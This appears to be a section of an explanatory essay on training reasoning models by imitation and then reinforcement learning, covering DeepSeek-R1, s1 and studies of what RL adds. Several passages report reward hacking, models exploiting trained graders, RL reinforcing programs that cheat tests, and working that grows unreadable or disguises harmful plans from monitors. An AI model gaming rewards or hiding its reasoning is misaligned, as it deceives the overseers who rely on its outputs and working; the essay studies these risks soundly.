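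In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) instead make the optimiser itself cautious. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent also believes that a very large loss is possible. Suppose it reliably earns 0.9 and thinks an unfamiliar scheme could earn 1, or lose 1,000. The scheme is worth trying only if the agent puts the chance of the loss below about 1 in 10,000. An agent that is doing well therefore has a strong reason to avoid new schemes. It can also hand control to a mentor, but the mentor must be safe in the unfamiliar situations where the agent needs help.

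## Language models that learn from human text and then from rewards

The game-playing programs in the last section imitated people first and optimised afterwards. Developers now train most leading language models in the same order. A base model learns only to predict text, most of which people wrote. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. The result is a reasoning model, which writes out its working, or chain of thought, before it answers.

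*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in detail for two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek built both from a base model with 671 billion parameters that had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The text came from ordinary web pages and e-books. The company didn't deliberately include text written by AI, but some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.

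### One step of the reward training

For each question, the model writes 16 answers, each with its own chain of thought. A program compares the final answers with the correct one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. (The model also earns a reward for laying out its working and answer in the right format.) If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, the training program calculates

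$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

It then makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Nobody grades the working, so bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer is reinforced as much as good reasoning.

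If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. With a 1% chance of success per answer, this happens 85% of the time. AlphaGo Zero never had this problem, because every game of Go has a winner, even when both players move at random. A language model has to be good enough to solve a hard problem occasionally before RL can help, and it gets that good by imitation. Guo and colleagues found that RL didn't meaningfully improve the first models they tried, which had 7 and 16 billion parameters, but worked well on larger ones.

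They also tried a tree search like AlphaGo's, but couldn't get it to improve the model round after round. A text has far more possible continuations than a board position, and it is hard to train a network to judge unfinished answers well enough to guide the search.

R1-Zero's training included a weak version of the KL penalty from the previous section. The penalty measured the model's distance from a reference model, which the team replaced with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. It therefore limited how fast the model could change, but not how far it could eventually move from the text it had first learned to imitate.

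### Training without human examples

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model to imitate worked solutions. Guo and colleagues skipped this stage for R1-Zero, arguing that human examples cap a model's performance and keep it from exploring ways of reasoning that people don't use. Written solutions also tend to omit the checking and second thoughts that a model needs to learn.

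The main test was the 2024 AIME, an American contest for high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, during which it attempted about 5.3 million answers. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%, well above the average human entrant's score.

The chains of thought also grew longer, eventually reaching thousands of tokens, though the model wasn't rewarded for length. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" appeared five to seven times as often by the end. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000.

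Guo and colleagues present this as evidence that a model with the right incentives can develop advanced ways of reasoning by itself. But longer answers contain more of most words, so some of the increase may come from length alone. The surge in "wait" also came at about the time the team doubled the maximum answer length, a change that made both length and accuracy jump.

R1-Zero also started from human reasoning. Its base model had read a great deal of mathematics and code, and the team says this allowed it to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. To check whether the method depended on text from earlier reasoning models, the team also applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI released the first such model. The RL version solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, against 7.9% for the standard version. Qwen2-Math-7B therefore didn't need a reasoning model to copy, but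 it too had first learned from human text.

### Copying what the rewards produced

R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the team alternated between imitation and RL:

| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 15.6% | |
| R1-Zero: RL on the base model | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| R1, stage 1: the base model imitates thousands of tidied-up R1-Zero answers | 59.0% | 71.7% |
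| R1, stage 2: RL on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| R1, stage 3: the base model imitates 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Finished R1: RL on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 83.3% |

For stage 3, the team returned to the base model and trained it on examples that included about 600,000 correct reasoning answers sampled from the stage 2 model. The resulting model scored 78.1%, slightly more than the 74.0% of the model it imitated, probably because it learned only from that model's correct answers. It also matched R1-Zero. Imitation can therefore reproduce nearly all the benefit of RL once RL has produced good answers to imitate.

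For smaller models, imitation worked better than RL. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, reached 47.0% on the AIME after the team trained it by RL for more than 10,000 steps. The same base model reached 72.6% by imitating the 800,000 examples, with no RL of its own.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, had Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer them, and selected only 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate these examples raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors, or about 7 processor-hours, whereas the RL run for the much larger R1-Zero took about 101,000.

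Only 53.6% of the examples had correct answers, so the model probably didn't learn much mathematics from them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the model. That seems broadly right, but the choice of examples still mattered, since 1,000 chosen at random worked much less well. Before seeing the examples, the model had also been trained to follow instructions, so it wasn't purely an imitator of text.

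The examples also came from another reasoning model. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version called s1.1 replaced the Gemini examples with chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with RL. So s1 is good evidence that imitation can pass on a way of reasoning with little training, but not that imitating people would have produced that way of reasoning.

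These models scored a little below the models they imitated, as the ceiling argument predicts. At its best, s1 solved 17 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 18 for Gemini, its source. The 32-billion-parameter copy of R1 scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1.

In January 2025, R1 outperformed 96.3% of human participants on the programming-contest site Codeforces. It scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek reports that experts with web access did better, but Muennighoff and colleagues cite an expert score of 69.7%, which is below R1's. Newer models are considerably stronger.

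Filtering what a model copies makes it hard to separate imitation from optimisation. Suppose a model answers a difficult question correctly 5% of the time. Its developers could collect 100 answers, keep the five or so that are right, train the model to imitate them, and repeat. Every training step would be imitation, yet the model would get steadily better at whatever the filter selects for, much as in expert iteration. A rule that banned reinforcement learning but allowed this would leave most of the dangers of training on rewards in place.

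### More time and more copies

The ways for an imitation to exceed human performance described in the first section included giving it more time and running more copies of it. Language models offer a partial test of both.

Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 reason for longer by stopping it from ending its chain of thought and inserting the word "Wait". In one example, s1 had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the insertion it reread the question and found the third. This method raised s1's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%. The gains levelled off after about six insertions, and too many could make the model repeat itself.

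Taking a majority vote among many answers helped less. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a long chain of thought, scored 9.3% on the AIME with one answer and 13.4% with a majority vote among 64. On a wider set of contest problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8%, using an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. A vote among 16 of its answers barely improved its score, even though together they used more tokens than R1.

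Guo and colleagues explain that independent answers can't build on one another. Voting did help R1, whose AIME score rose from 79.8% to 86.7%.

Extra time seems to help a model mainly if it has learned to notice errors and try other approaches. Most published text contains people's conclusions without the hours of false starts behind them, so a model that imitates it may not learn these skills well. That is a practical problem for proposals such as HCH, which assume that a copy of a person would use an hour well because the person would.

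### Success within many tries

R1-Zero's base model could already solve some AIME problems some of the time. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RL gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They counted a problem as solved if a model got it right at least once in $k$ tries. If the chance of success on each try is $p$, the probability of this is

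$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that succeeds 5% of the time on each try has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 tries.

This measure can reverse the ranking of a base model and its RL-trained version. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and RL raises its success rate to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. With a single try at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 64 tries at each, the trained model solves only one, while the base model will probably solve both.

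Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one try, but their base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 tries than its RL-trained version did. In another experiment, single-try accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share of questions the model could solve within 256 tries fell. AlphaGo's designers had noticed a similar loss of variety when they trained their imitation network to win.

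Raising the temperature wasn't enough to restore the lost variety. In a separate test, adding a KL penalty left single-try performance about the same but made performance over 128 tries much worse.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Random guessing has about a 64% chance of finding the right answer to an AIME problem within 1,024 tries. The researchers therefore read the working for some of the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked from a school-level maths set, and to five of six from the AIME, leaving out one unclear case. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass all its tests.

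Finally, Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model might have written the RL-trained model's answers. On two AIME problems, the RL-trained model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to write. This is a small sample, but it supports their conclusion that RL had mostly selected from answers the base model could already produce. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers from R1, a stronger model, consistently outperformed its own base model, however many tries each had.

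They suggest that current RL methods may explore too little, and that models might discover more if they could act in an environment over many turns. They don't claim that RL can never add abilities.

### What RL adds

Even if RL only makes a model more reliable, the practical gain is large. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question can't tell which one of 64 attempts is correct. Reliability can also make longer tasks feasible. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time completes the task about once in a million tries, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time.

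*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument using theory and experiments. It claims that RL improves a model's performance on small subtasks it can already solve, and that these then combine into lines of reasoning the base model lacked.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the most striking counterexample. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of a family of artificial problems, designed to require unfamiliar strategies, within 128 tries. After RL in several stages, it solved all of them. The model's initial chance of success may not have been exactly zero, but RL that rewarded only complete solutions would have had almost nothing to reinforce. The result suggests that well-designed stages can lead a model to solutions it would almost never have found by itself. Such stages are much easier to design for artificial problems than for most real ones.

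*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found evidence for both sides. It examined 29 school-level maths problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each, and a single try succeeded 23.5% of the time on average. In a separate experiment, much of the early improvement came from learning to present answers in the expected format. But 2,000 further steps of training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient marking, which the paper describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

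Studies of what changes inside the models also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features related to reasoning that were inactive early in RL and active by the end, and interpreted them as abilities that RL created. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models internally represent arithmetic errors and concluded that RL changes which outputs a model produces but not those representations. Both could be right, since they measured different things. Alternatively, the 13 features may belong to abilities the base model already had but rarely used.

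The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved and cites a formal result that RL of this kind can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. That fits the formula in the previous section, where no reward could raise a probability of zero. But language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice progress depends on how small the probability is and whether the reward recognises partial success. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes evidence that RL can teach models to combine skills from their earlier training, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

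Most of these findings are compatible. RL strengthens behaviours a model already shows occasionally, and a long series of such improvements can produce results the original model would almost never have reached. People can reasonably disagree about whether to call that a new ability. The experiments with exact figures above mostly used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the findings may be different for much larger models trained with much more RL.

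### Where checkable rewards run out

R1's training relied on questions that a program could mark. They included 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems. The team excluded mathematical proofs because they are difficult to check automatically.

Even when answers can be checked, the checks can miss errors. Two of the contest sites that supplied some of DeepSeek's programming examples don't publish their tests, so the team had a language model write new ones. The team discarded any test that rejected correct programs, then selected tests that exposed faults in incorrect ones. A program with a fault that none of the tests detects still counts as a success.

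For general requests, such as writing, no program could tell a good answer from a bad one, so DeepSeek trained a reward model to score how helpful answers were. The reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another of DeepSeek's language models had compared. Training on its scores led to reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while the language model's performance in programming contests fell. To limit this, the team used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

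Guo and colleagues also tried grading each step of the model's reasoning, but decided that the benefits were too small to justify it. It was hard to define a step and harder to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the trained grader. MONA could have similar problems because it also depends on somebody judging steps well, although DeepSeek was trying to make its model more capable rather than to prevent cheating.

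They expect machines trained by these methods to surpass people at any task that a reliable checker can evaluate, however hard people find it. They regard large-scale RL as an open problem for tasks without such a checker, which include most real decisions, such as where to build a hospital.

### How human the reasoning remains

If RL mostly selects from what a base model already writes, a reasoning model might keep much of the human character of its training text. R1-Zero gives this idea some support. Its reward didn't specify how it should reason, yet it came to write "wait" and go back over its work, much as a person might. The comparison by Yue and colleagues also supports the idea, because the RL-trained model's answers remained typical of the base model.

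But RL can make very rare human behaviour typical. Suppose a base model has a one in 1,000 chance of writing a program that cheats to pass the tests, and a one in 10,000 chance of writing one that works. Since both get full reward, RL will mostly reinforce the cheating. The model would still be copying something that people do, but it would do it almost every time.

R1-Zero also moved away from ordinary human writing. It mixed languages within a chain of thought and tended to write "we" or avoid the first person altogether. R1 sounds more like a person because DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, used a language model to rewrite more in the same way, and trained R1 to imitate the results. The company preferred the first person because users find it more engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that this style could lead users to trust the model too much,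 and say that it mainly reflects their own design choices, not human-like intelligence. R1's conversational style is therefore poor evidence that a human character survived the RL.

Readable working matters for safety because people can search it for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful, a property researchers call monitorability. RL that rewards only the final answer does nothing to keep the working readable. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, the working mixed languages more and more as RL continued, unless the team added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly reduced the model's programming performance, which gives developers a reason to accept working that people can't follow.

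A model's working can also reveal things its answer leaves out. On HarmBench, a test that includes many harmful requests, R1 had a safety score of 58% when DeepSeek hid its working and 35% when it didn't. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built from the same base model, scored 67%. All three scores are for the models without DeepSeek's external safety filter. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 safety questions, 25.2% of R1's responses were unsafe, compared with 17.6% of V3's. The gaps between R1 and V3 don't measure the effect of RL alone, because the two models' training differed in other ways. Part of the HarmBench gap also arose because R1 reproduced copyrighted material such as song lyrics.

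DeepSeek's safety reward covered R1's reasoning as well as its answers. Such a reward may teach a model to avoid harmful plans, or it may only teach the model to disguise them, as the loan model in the MONA experiments disguised applicants' nationality.
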